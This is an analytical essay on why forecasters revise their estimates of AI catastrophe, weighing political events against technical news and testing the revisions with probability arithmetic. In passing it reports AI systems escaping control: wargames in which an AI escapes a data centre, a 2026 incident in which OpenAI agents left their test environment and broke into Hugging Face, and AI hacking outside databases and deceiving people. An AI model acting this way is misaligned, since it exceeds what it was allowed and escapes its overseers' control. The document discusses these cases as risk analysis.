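Plan A might also backfire. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the computing power that would build up during a slowdown to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed after several years, companies would restart the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo acknowledges the danger and guesses that 100 times more computing power would make AI research about ten times faster. The scenario therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy, with kill switches that both governments can use. The United States would also put its new centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly seize them. Kokotajlo thinks a failed deal would then leave the world no worse off than no deal.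 But if governments kept the slowdown and dropped these unpopular safeguards, a failed Plan A could well be more dangerous than Plan D.

People who believe that only a complete halt would work may rank the levels in the same order, but they see much smaller gaps between most of them. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if AI research continues in anything like its present form. The commenter, who admitted to having only skimmed the scenario, wrote that regulating the research "in complicated ways" would not lower the risk of extinction much. Nate Soares, who wants a halt, also doubts that Plan A would work as written, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He still called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, mainly because the attempt might produce evidence that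 persuaded world leaders to shut development down.

The authors also describe that other plan, which they call Plan S. They are sympathetic to it and think it might even be better than Plan A. They recommend against it because they expect countries would abandon a complete shutdown within a decade or so, and alignment researchers would have learned less by then than under Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might change sides if he became convinced such deals could last for decades. So the disagreement is partly about diplomacy, and political news could help settle it.

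Critics who doubt the danger have little reason to track how likely Plan A is. Timothy B. Lee, who doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, found the whole scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Semafor reports that accelerationists have also criticised it.

### When danger creates political will

The formula treats the chance of each level and the risk at that level as separate numbers, but they may share a cause. Governments are more likely to act if AI has already frightened them, and AI is more likely to frighten them if it is hard to control. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that true political change happens only in a crisis. Alexander says the team published the scenario so that a plan would be ready when the crisis came.

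Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 80% without an international deal and 40% with one. If it is easy, the chance is 20% without a deal and 10% with one. A deal halves the risk in both cases. But hard alignment leads to more alarming incidents, so governments make a deal 40% of the time if alignment is hard and only 10% if it is easy.

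Four out of five deals then happen in the world where alignment is hard. The chance of catastrophe is 34% given a deal and 44% given no deal, a difference of 10 points. If governments made a deal regardless of how hard alignment is, the average risk would fall from 50% to 25%. A forecaster who has just heard that governments have signed a deal should use the 10-point difference, because the signing is also some evidence that alignment is hard. A campaigner deciding whether a deal is worth fighting for should use the 25-point difference.

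A hostile administration may matter less than it seems to. If a serious enough accident would change almost any president's policy, the current president's opinions are a poor guide to what the government will do when AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. He mentioned several political decisions that completely reversed what the same people had said two years before.

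The reversal might come too late. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. In many of them, national leaders let the situation get out of hand and tried to shut everything down only after an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, by which time it was usually too late. About four games ended with governments agreeing on an international shutdown, but the rogue AI that prompted it was still loose on the internet, and the United States or China was running a secret project. These results mostly reflect what the players and organisers already believed, so they are weak evidence about real governments, but they give a concrete reason to doubt that danger will reliably lead governments to act in time.

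About ten of the exercises began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But in about two of them, the governments only restricted computing power and learned little about alignment over several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Alexander points out that real treaties don't always last either. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A would have to last more than ten. Even if the two countries signed such a deal, a forecaster would still have to estimate the chance that it would survive the next few American elections.

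## Whether the political events should have been expected

A forecaster who considers future elections and treaties has already factored some political events into her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. If she thought a government would probably regulate AI, and it does, she has little reason to change her estimate. An event should change it only to the extent that it surprises her.

Daniel Kokotajlo used this reasoning when he explained his lower estimate in 2023. Alongside the encouraging news, he listed two bad developments. Many people were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that turned language models into agents, and Google DeepMind was apparently starting a huge new project. But he had "priced in" both, because he had always expected the other big companies to take notice and start racing.

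### Conservation of expected evidence

This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If she expects her estimate to be lower on average next year, she already has a reason to lower it today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if governments respond seriously to AI and 40% if they don't. An optimist about governments gives a serious response a 75% chance, so her estimate is

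0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

Her estimate falls by 5 points if the response comes and rises by 15 if it doesn't. The fall is three times as likely as the rise but a third as large, so her expected change is zero.

A doubter gives the response only a 50% chance. He starts at 30% and moves 10 points in either direction.

After a serious response, both forecasters put the risk at 20%. He has revised twice as much as she has, although they always agreed about how much a response would help. So a large revision after a summit may mean that the forecaster thought the summit very important, or only that they had expected very little from governments.

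### Allowing for a reversal

Now suppose that a later government might undo the response and return the risk to 40%. Both forecasters put the chance of this at 40%. News of a response then brings their estimates down only to

0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 40% = 28%

Their earlier estimates must also be higher than before, since even a good response might not last.

| | Optimist | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 31% | 34% |
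| After the response | 28% | 28% |
| After the rollback | 40% | 40% |

The rollback raises the optimist's and the doubter's estimates by 12 points each. Their earlier disagreement no longer matters, because it was about whether governments would respond at all. Over the whole period, though, the optimist's estimate has risen by nine points and the doubter's by six, because the optimist had counted on governments more.

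They would react differently to the rollback itself if they had disagreed about how long the response would last. If the optimist had given a reversal only a 10% chance, her estimate would have been 22% after the response, and the rollback would have raised it by 18 points. The estimate of someone who had forgotten that a reversal was possible would have fallen to 20% and then risen by 20 points, eight of which would correct a mistake made in 2023.

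The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so the revocation was close to certain once Trump won in November. If the doubter raised the chance of a reversal from 40% to 95% on election night, his estimate rose from 28% to 39%, and the revocation in January added only one more point. A forecaster who raised her estimate sharply on inauguration day was therefore about eleven weeks late.

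The real rollback was also partial. The American testing institute survived and some states passed their own laws, which is a reason to revise estimates by less than the example suggests.

### Carlsmith's argument about predictable changes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote an essay in 2023 about people who become much more worried each time a company releases an impressive new model. He argued that if they had expected the model to be impressive, they should have been worried already.

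He also explained that conservation of expected evidence allows a rational person to predict the direction of their next revision, which people sometimes think is impossible. Someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99.

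Carlsmith gave a similar example about AI. In it, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. They should think that their estimate will probably rise, but only by eight points, and that it has a 20% chance of falling by 32.

The principle does limit how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. Suppose someone at 10% gave themselves a 60% chance of reaching 20%. Their expected future probability would be at least 12%, even if every other outcome took them to zero, so they should already be at 12% or more. By the same rule, someone at 1% should give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

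This is a problem for people who say they will take the danger seriously once the right authorities do. Carlsmith imagined a sceptic who stays below one in a thousand until the argument has appeared somewhere like *Nature*. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would take the sceptic above 1%, then the sceptic's estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The same applies to a sceptic who is waiting for governments to show concern, since in early 2023 a summit on AI safety within a few years was plausible.

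For falls, the limit applies to the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they should put at most a 1% chance on ever dropping to 99%. Carlsmith questioned having "so little hope of future hope," and anyone who thinks an effective treaty is a real possibility should not be that certain of doom. The rule hardly constrains falls from lower estimates. A person at 30% could rationally be up to 93% sure of being at 25% later. One reader of the essay pointed out that a person at 10% can consistently expect a 60% chance of falling to 5%, as long as there is a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%.

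Large rises are easier to test. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reports an estimate that had been 3.38% about a year earlier. Someone at 3.38% should see at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%. The rise could still be rational, since things with a 19% chance happen often. Most of it came from a new method of calculation, not from news.

Carlsmith thought people misjudge how future events will affect them mostly because they imagine those events too abstractly. A young man who enlists may know that the trenches will be horrible, but he does not feel it until he is in one. Someone might likewise guess that meeting a frighteningly clever model would lead them to put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, then meet one and put it at 50%. Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that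 the kind of AI that could cause it would arrive at 65%. This implied a risk of less than 8% if such AI arrived. He realised that he would be more frightened than that if he were actually facing such a machine, and decided that 5% had been too low.

Political news can produce the same effect. A forecaster might have said in 2023 that a hostile administration would put her estimate at 25%, then watched JD Vance's speech in Paris and felt that 35% was closer. If the speech was roughly what she had imagined, the extra ten points did not come from new information. Either her earlier guess was too low or her reaction was too strong. Carlsmith usually trusts the later judgement because the person making it has seen more. But he makes an exception for known biases, since someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't adopt the estimate of a crash that they expect to have on the plane. If a forecaster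 already detests the president, her reaction to political news probably reflects this kind of bias more than it reflects better-informed judgement.

### Gradual changes and repeated news

An estimate can also rise a little every year without any dramatic news. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a short forum post, defends people who revise in this way against the complaint that they should move straight to where the trend is heading. Its example is someone who thinks that AI will destroy humanity unless somebody solves alignment first, at some random time. Each year without a solution should slightly raise that person's estimate of catastrophe, and a solution would lower it a lot.

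The same can happen with a treaty. Suppose a forecaster gives an effective treaty a 10% chance of being signed in each of the next five years, so 50% in all, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with a treaty and 40% without one. Her estimate starts at 30% and, if no treaty is signed, should rise to 31.1% after one year, then 32.5%, 34.3%, 36.7% and finally 40%. In the first year, a 90% chance of rising by 1.1 points balances a 10% chance of falling by 10 points. Her estimate can rise without any governance event because each year that passes without a treaty makes one less likely.

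But a steady trend can also be a sign of error. A commenter on the post described hearing one person after another announce that they had come to believe something, without learning why. They might all be relying on the same evidence, in which case a listener who revises fully after each announcement will count that evidence repeatedly and revise too much.

Anyone who followed the governance events of 2023 could have counted the same evidence more than once. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed officials in several countries at once, and the same few experts were involved in several of the events. Yoshua Bengio, for example, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, then led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. A forecaster who lowered her estimate after the extinction statement, again after Biden's executive order and again after the Bletchley summit might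 have counted one rise in concern three times. By November, a summit was much less surprising than it would have been in January.

### Whether pessimists underrated society

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that many people worried about AI should have expected governments to respond. He thought they had relied on the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", that the public and politicians would either miss the danger until it was too late or do little about it. Barnett had been saying for over a year that broad safety regulation was by far the most likely outcome, so, like the optimist in the example, he had less reason to lower his estimate.

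In 2022, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn published a scenario in which someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and another model tries to start a cult to free itself from its data centre. The public forgets such incidents as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who writes about how people respond to large risks, replied that this reaction was implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more, but that harm from a new and poorly understood technology that was improving every year would make them afraid of what came next.

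Schubert's argument can't be dismissed as hindsight, because he described the general error in 2016. He called it "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to assume that humanity will do nothing as a disaster approaches.

Barnett gave three reasons to expect a sensible response: people often think ahead and listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over several years, and people would naturally be concerned about AI killing everyone. He was also struck that the response had come so early, while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He expected rules to become stricter as AI became more important, and gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of them.

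Others were more surprised. Aaron Bergman guessed that, as of 2018, the chance of the American government doing something at least this good, relative to AI progress, was about 1%. Schubert commented that anyone who believed this must have had a model that was "seriously wrong". A forecaster who was this wrong about how governments would react to GPT-4 should lower her estimate of the probability of catastrophe and also reconsider what she expects governments to do after a serious accident.

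### The objections to Barnett

Several commenters replied that people in AI safety had helped bring about the response through hard work, and might have to keep working for it to continue. If the commenters were right, the pessimists could have been correct about what governments would do without such pressure. Barnett thought the timing suggested that the new language models were the main cause of the response.

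Another commenter suggested China as a test, since worries about extinction had less influence there. China had still regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and then required companies to test what their generative AI produced. The same commenter thought that worries about extinction had shaped key parts of the Biden order. The best reading of the evidence seems to be that governments would have regulated AI without these worries, but might have paid much less attention to the dangers that a p(doom) estimate covers.

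Some commenters questioned whether the rules would work. One expected companies to capture their regulators, as the tobacco and asbestos industries had done for decades. Another doubted that anyone had the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds of deception, so that even a well-meant testing rule might achieve little. A third was only slightly encouraged by the events of 2023 and said that little short of a complete stop would make them much less alarmed. Barnett accepted that some of these disagreements were really about how hard alignment is.

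The most useful objections were about what would happen next. One commenter gave a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly call the Biden order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Another thought Barnett was drawing his conclusion too early and warned that the trend could reverse, as it did in the case of the order, which was later revoked.

Barnett said he was predicting a long-term trend, and he did not claim that the rules of 2023 were sufficient. Events since then partly support him. The administration that revoked the order was restricting particular models by June 2026, after AI had become more capable and more alarming. Governments seem to react when AI frightens them, as Barnett and Schubert expected, but the reaction can fade between scares. A forecaster who accepted Barnett's argument in 2023 had good reason to lower her estimate,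 but not to assume that each government would build on the last one's work.

### When a good response is still a disappointment

Good news about governments can even raise an estimate. The participant who told Kokotajlo that their own p(doom) had gone up still thought things were going better than their median prediction, the middle of the range they had expected. The exchange probably dates from May 2023, because Kokotajlo mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's public warning at the start of that month but not the extinction statement of 30 May.

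Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the risk is 95% if governments and companies ignore the danger, 80% if they make a mediocre effort and 20% if they respond extremely well. Two forecasters both think there is a 55% chance that the danger will be ignored. The first gives a mediocre effort 15% and an excellent one 30%:

0.55 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = about 70%

The second has almost no hope of an excellent response, and gives the two efforts 43% and 2%:

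0.55 × 95% + 0.43 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = about 87%

Then the two forecasters see a mediocre effort to address the danger and conclude that it will not get any better. Each had thought the danger would probably be ignored, so events have gone better than the median outcome each expected. Both now put the probability of catastrophe at 80%, which is about ten points higher than the first forecaster's earlier estimate and about seven points lower than the second's.

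The participant resembles the first forecaster, and Kokotajlo resembles the second. The participant's higher figure does not mean that they thought the pause letter or Hinton's warning had done harm.

The participant had raised their estimate partly for a technical reason, since they had also lost hope that AI would stall before reaching human level. They had also wanted the leading companies to talk clearly about existential risk, and within weeks the heads of three such companies signed the extinction statement. A consistent forecaster who had raised their estimate because companies weren't talking clearly about the risk should then have lowered it a little.

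### A test for changing one's mind too much

Someone who follows the news closely may revise an estimate many times without learning much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin introduced a way to detect this by comparing how much a person's probability has moved with how much more certain the person has become. Their method doesn't require knowing the right estimate.

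Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so it is negative if the person has become less certain.

For a rational person, the two quantities are equal on average. If a probability goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction works out as

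(2p − 1)(p − q)

Conservation of expected evidence requires the average of q to equal p, so the average of this expression is zero. The optimist from the start of this section is a simple example. Her estimate starts at 25%, with a 75% chance of falling to 20% and a 25% chance of rising to 40%. Her average movement and average reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0075.

Now take a forecaster whose p(doom) went from 30% to 25% after the Bletchley summit and then to 35% after Trump's return:

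movement = 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125

uncertainty reduction = (0.30 × 0.70) − (0.35 × 0.65) = −0.0175

A rational person's movement and reduction in uncertainty need to match only on average, over all the ways events could have gone, and one person has lived through only one of them. So although she has moved and become less certain, that isn't enough to show she overreacted. If each change had gone the other way, from 30% up to 35% and then down to 25%, her movement would still have been 0.0125, but her uncertainty would have fallen by 0.0225, and she would have seemed to move too little. Even a rational person who starts at 30% and receives bad news will become less certain, unless the news takes them above 70%.

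A single series can fail the test only if it moves a great deal. Someone who starts at 30% has an initial uncertainty of 0.21, which is also the upper limit on their average total movement. So there is at most a 5% chance that their total movement will reach 4.2, which would take 420 changes of ten points each. Augenblick and Rabin have a stricter limit for some cases, but no published p(doom) has come close to that either.

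Irrational updating is easier to detect when an estimate swings back and forth regularly. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational person should see less than a 0.5% chance of their estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Someone whose estimate moved that much with every White House reversal would soon look irrational.

Some evidence suggests that people overreact to political news. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters changed their predictions 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who made large changes on one question tended to do so on others. By contrast, prices on the sports betting market Betfair moved almost exactly as much as was justified, once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like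 trading noise.

The main problem may be that people overreact to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes people who infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. In its simulations, such people revise their estimates too much early on, when most of the evidence is weak, and too little near the end. A summit declaration is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, so people probably revise somewhat too much after summits. A verified treaty between the United States and China would be much stronger evidence, and people might revise too little in response.

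Testing this on p(doom) itself would take far more data than anyone has. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their statistical test only on collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3. The revisions by Jay Bailey, Kokotajlo and the writer at 17.42% have a total movement of less than 0.05. Hundreds more revisions would be less informative than the same number of independent ones, because the forecasters are all estimating the chance of roughly the same event and reacting to the same news. If they all became more worried after one bad year, they would appear to have overreacted together, even if the news had justified every revision.

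## Separating political reasons from technical ones

The governance events of 2023, 2025 and 2026 all came within months of important technical news, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed someone's p(doom).

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the pause letter followed within about two weeks. *2023 news on AI safety, animal welfare, global health and more* compares White House press briefings from March and June to show how fast officials' attitudes changed. In early 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI while new reasoning models were leading many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

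In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of the month. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, it emerged in August that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied. By September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes Amodei in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) and complains that nearly everyone agreed almost overnight. Ferguson considers this a bad sign because he thinks rational decisions are least likely once everybody is talking about an issue.

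### What it would take to separate them

In principle, political news changes how likely a forecaster thinks each political future is, and technical news changes the risk she sees in each one. Take the forecaster who gave an effective brake on AI a 40% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 5% with a brake and 25% without one, or 17% overall. Suppose an election cuts the chance of a brake to 10%. In the same month, a new model persuades her that the two risks are really 10% and 35%. Her estimate becomes

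0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 35% = 32.5%

The election alone would have raised the estimate by 6 points, to 23%, and the model alone would have raised it by 8 points, to 25%. Together they raised it by 15.5 points. The extra 1.5 points arise because losing the brake adds more risk when AI is more dangerous. To separate the effects this way, a reader would need the chance of a brake and the risk with and without one, each before and after the changes. Forecasters rarely publish all six numbers.

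One event can also affect both the political and technical parts of an estimate. Jay Bailey lowered his estimate in 2023 because governments had reacted to GPT-4, so a technical event led to his revision. It still makes sense to call the revision political, because GPT-4 itself had hardly changed his view of AI.

Other cases are harder to classify. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* predicts that many companies will share the revenue from AI, and treats this as good news partly because governance can then restrain each of them. It also argues that a company with a smaller share of the revenue will find it harder to justify the enormous data centres that future models need. The first reason is political and the second is economic, but both depend on the same market forecast.

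### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, the forum writer whose estimate rose to 17.42%, was studying mathematics at George Washington University when he published his first figure. He itemised his reasoning for both estimates, so readers can see which beliefs changed.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, estimated the probability that each of eleven claims was true. The list came from Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who argues that anyone who rejects the case for doom must accept at least one of them. Each claim is a reason to expect that AI will not destroy humanity, so a lower probability makes catastrophe more likely. Robins treated the fifth and sixth claims as one, and took both to mean that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it before it took over. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at all significant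 cognitive tasks, and Robins took "soon" to mean by 2040. Superalignment means making superintelligent AI do what its creators want.

| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | Technical |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | No change |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | No change |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | Technical and philosophical |
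| 5–6. AI development is safe, and progress will be manageable | 20% | 30% | Technical and political |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50%, then 25% | 25% | Technical (in June 2025) |
| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% | 20% | No change |
| 9. Peace will follow once superalignment is solved | 80% | 80% | No change |
| 10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | No change |
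| 11. Predicting AI doom is bad reasoning | True but mostly irrelevant | Probably wrong | Neither |

The later post gives the earlier figure as 3.38%, not 2.76%, because Robins had revised his probability for the seventh claim. He published 2.76% on 12 June 2025. By 23 June he had read research by Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents and halved that probability, which raised the result of his calculation from 30.6% to 37.5%. Multiplying by the same discounts as before then gave 3.38%. He updated the post on his own site, but the copy on the forum kept the old title.

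His three discounts were for considerations outside the chain of claims. He multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because skilled forecasters put the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not seem alarmed.

#### What changed in the chain of claims

By August 2026 his result before any adjustment was 42.2%. Most of it comes from one route, in which AGI arrives by 2040, goes far beyond human ability, threatens people, has bad aims and nobody stops it:

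0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 32.9%

The other 9.3 points are almost entirely for futures in which AI turns out to be well behaved but peace does not follow.

Only three probabilities changed between late June 2025 and August 2026. When the changes are applied in order, the one to the first claim adds 4.4 points to the result, the one to the fourth adds 5.0, and the one to the combined fifth and sixth subtracts 4.7. Robins attributed the first change to better AI agents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. For the fourth claim, he cited AI systems that had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking outside databases, though he had also become more doubtful that objective moral truths exist.

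Only the change that lowered his estimate had a political reason. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, he says that AI's dangers have emerged gradually, through incidents that do limited harm, and that companies and officials have responded to them. The first observation is technical and the second is political, but the second matters just as much, since early incidents reduce the risk only if they leave time to respond and people do respond. He lowered this probability from 20% to 10% and did not say how much of the reduction he attributes to each observation. Without the reduction, his published figure would have been 19.3%.

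#### What changed in the adjustments

Most of the rise to 17.42% came from replacing the discounts. Under the old ones, his new probabilities would have given only 3.8%. Starting from 3.38%, the rise can be broken down like this:

- Dropping the discount for calm developers and officials raises the figure to 5.6%.
- Dropping the discount for failed predictions of doom raises it to 7.5%.
- Replacing the large discount for skilled forecasters with a weighted average raises it to 15.5%.
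- Using the new probabilities for the claims raises it to 17.4%.

In this order, dropping the discount that involves officials accounts for 2.3 of the 14 points. If he had dropped it last, after every other change had brought his figure to 10.5%, it would have added 7 points. Neither order is more correct; the results differ because the discounts multiply, so removing one adds more points once the others are gone.

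Robins's account of the year in his 2026 post also omits an intermediate estimate of 8%, comparing only 17.42% with 3.38%. He defended the 3% in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), published on 15 July, but was persuaded to raise it to 8% before the episode ended. He weakened all three discounts, from 0.75 to 0.8, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7. The last change was partly a response to former officials' endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Shapira had read to him. Praise from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, did not move Robins, but a warning from a former director at the White House National Security Council made him more worried.

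### When officials' alarm raises the estimate

Robins sees concern among officials as a reason both to lower the estimate and to raise it. Concerned officials are more likely to stop a dangerous AI, but their concern also suggests that people with access to secret information see a real danger.

Bailey counted only the first effect, because GPT-4 had not surprised him much and he could learn little about the danger from a minister's alarm. Robins had assumed in 2025 that officials and developers would be the first to notice if something was wrong. Two people could therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same summit, even if they agreed about what it would achieve.

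Robins may even have revised too little, because he only removed his earlier discount for calm among insiders. If their calm is evidence of safety, their alarm has to be evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders would stay calm 80% of the time if AI were safe and 48% of the time if it were dangerous. Calm would then multiply the odds of danger by 0.6, which is close to his old discount. Alarm would occur 20% of the time if AI were safe and 52% if it were dangerous, so it should multiply the odds by 2.6.

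His defence, that he no longer trusted insiders' calm, was reasonable. Developers, for example, might have considered the risk worth taking or felt unable to stop while others raced. A year earlier, a commenter who worked in government had advised him to drop officials from the calculation because they knew much less about new risks than he supposed. But if insiders' silence was no evidence of safety, their alarm may be only weak evidence of danger, so it is odd that he also cites experts becoming more vocal as a reason to drop the discount.

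The break-in at Hugging Face led another forum writer to much gloomier conclusions about institutions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the writer found a long list of Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, but still doubted, deep down, that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years. The incident changed that. The agents' behavior was a technical reason for alarm, but the writer also thought OpenAI had covered things up and disclosed them only when outsiders forced it to. In the writer's view, people might never have found out if Hugging Face had not gone public.

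The author concluded that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves and that society was mostly still not waking up. Robins, writing about the same summer, thought people were paying attention. Both could be right, since officials in Washington can take an interest while most of the public does not. But the incident lowered one part of Robins's estimate and made the other writer more afraid. They differed mainly in how they judged the reaction.

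### Revisions with technical explanations

Some forecasters attribute their revisions almost entirely to measurements of AI. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved up its forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and had added results from three recent models. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had also concluded that this length was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as they had previously expected.

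This revision changed dates, not p(doom), but an earlier date can raise p(doom) by leaving less time for a treaty. Such an increase would be partly political, even though every reason listed for the revision was technical.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a wave of revised forecasts after a METR report on AI research. In November 2026, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He wants governments and companies to pause because he thinks the danger is close, so his call for a pause does not make the forecast itself political.

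#### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton's reasons have also been mostly technical. When he left Google in May 2023, he said that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, because many copies of a model can learn different things and share what they learn instantly. He had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%. News reports presented this as an increase from his earlier 10%, but when asked on the programme whether he had changed his mind, he said "not really" before giving the range. He said AI was developing much faster than he had expected. He also argued politically that the profit motive would not keep people safe and that only government regulation could make large companies do more safety research.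 This argument explains why he thinks the risk is serious without regulation, but he did not say that any particular political event had raised it.

A year later he told CNN that he was probably more worried than before, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. He gave no new range. Gunitsky found people still citing him at 10–20% in September 2026, though American policy had reversed and partly reversed again since the radio interview. The range is so wide that his estimate could have moved within it for political reasons by much more than Bailey's did, and perhaps for technical reasons too.

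#### Yoshua Bengio

In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the probability of catastrophe at around 20%. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. He thought the chance of fending off such an attack was perhaps 50%. If the second probability was 80%, for example, the result is

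0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 20%

Government action could affect all three, though it probably matters most for the last, which depends on how well countries have prepared. He gave a technical reason for his new concern in 2023. ChatGPT and its successors had persuaded him that human-level AI might be years away rather than many decades.

In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic over the past year. He credited research at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to design AI with no goals of its own. He gave no new percentage. Washington had turned against AI safety during that same year, so either he thought the research mattered more than the politics or he was talking only about whether a technical solution exists. His support in October 2026 for a global safety organisation doesn't show which, since someone can want such a body whether their estimate is rising or falling.

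#### Nick Bostrom

The reader who guessed that Bostrom's estimate had fallen based that guess partly on Bostrom's approval of the public attention to AI's dangers. But someone can welcome that attention and still think the danger has grown.

According to another listener's notes on Nick Bostrom's interview with Liv Boeree, his estimate of the risk from all dangers combined has risen. The notes connect the rise with his vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology will devastate civilisation unless people become much better at governing themselves. That would make politics part of the reason for his higher estimate, though the hypothesis concerns how the world is governed in general, not any recent law or summit.

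The notes are less clear about AI alone. Bostrom expected advanced AI somewhat sooner than before, which might raise the risk. He also thought it more likely that AI would take months or years, rather than hours or days, to go from human level to far beyond it, which would give people more time to react. He did not want to overstate any of these changes, and the notes include no percentage.

### The revisions compared

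The table lists the revisions whose direction is reasonably clear. "Political" includes how the public and companies respond to the danger, and "method" means the person changed how they reached the estimate. "Mixed" means the person gave reasons of more than one kind.

| Date | Person | Change | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Joe Carlsmith | Up from about 5% to above 10% | Method: he realised he would be more frightened if such AI actually arrived, as he explained in 2023 |
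| Spring 2023 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Down from 85% to 70% | Political: the public, elites and AI companies responded better than he expected |
| Spring 2023 | Participant who replied to Kokotajlo | Up, no figure | Mixed: less hope that AI would stall or that humanity would respond unusually well |
| 2023 | Writer of a separate forum post | Down, no figure | Mixed: politicians understood the problem, and early systems seemed less able to take over |
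| Late 2023 | Jay Bailey | Down from about 30% to about 25% | Political: governments took AI seriously after GPT-4 |
| Late 2023 | Second commenter in Bailey's thread | Down moderately, no figure | Political: the Overton window moved, though shorter timelines limited the fall |
| 2024 | Nick Bostrom | Up for all dangers together, no figure | Unclear, and known from a listener's notes |
| December 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton | From 10% to 10–20%, though he said "not really" | Technical: faster progress than he expected |
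| June 2025 | Liam Robins | Up from 2.76% to 3.38% | Technical: research on misaligned AI agents |
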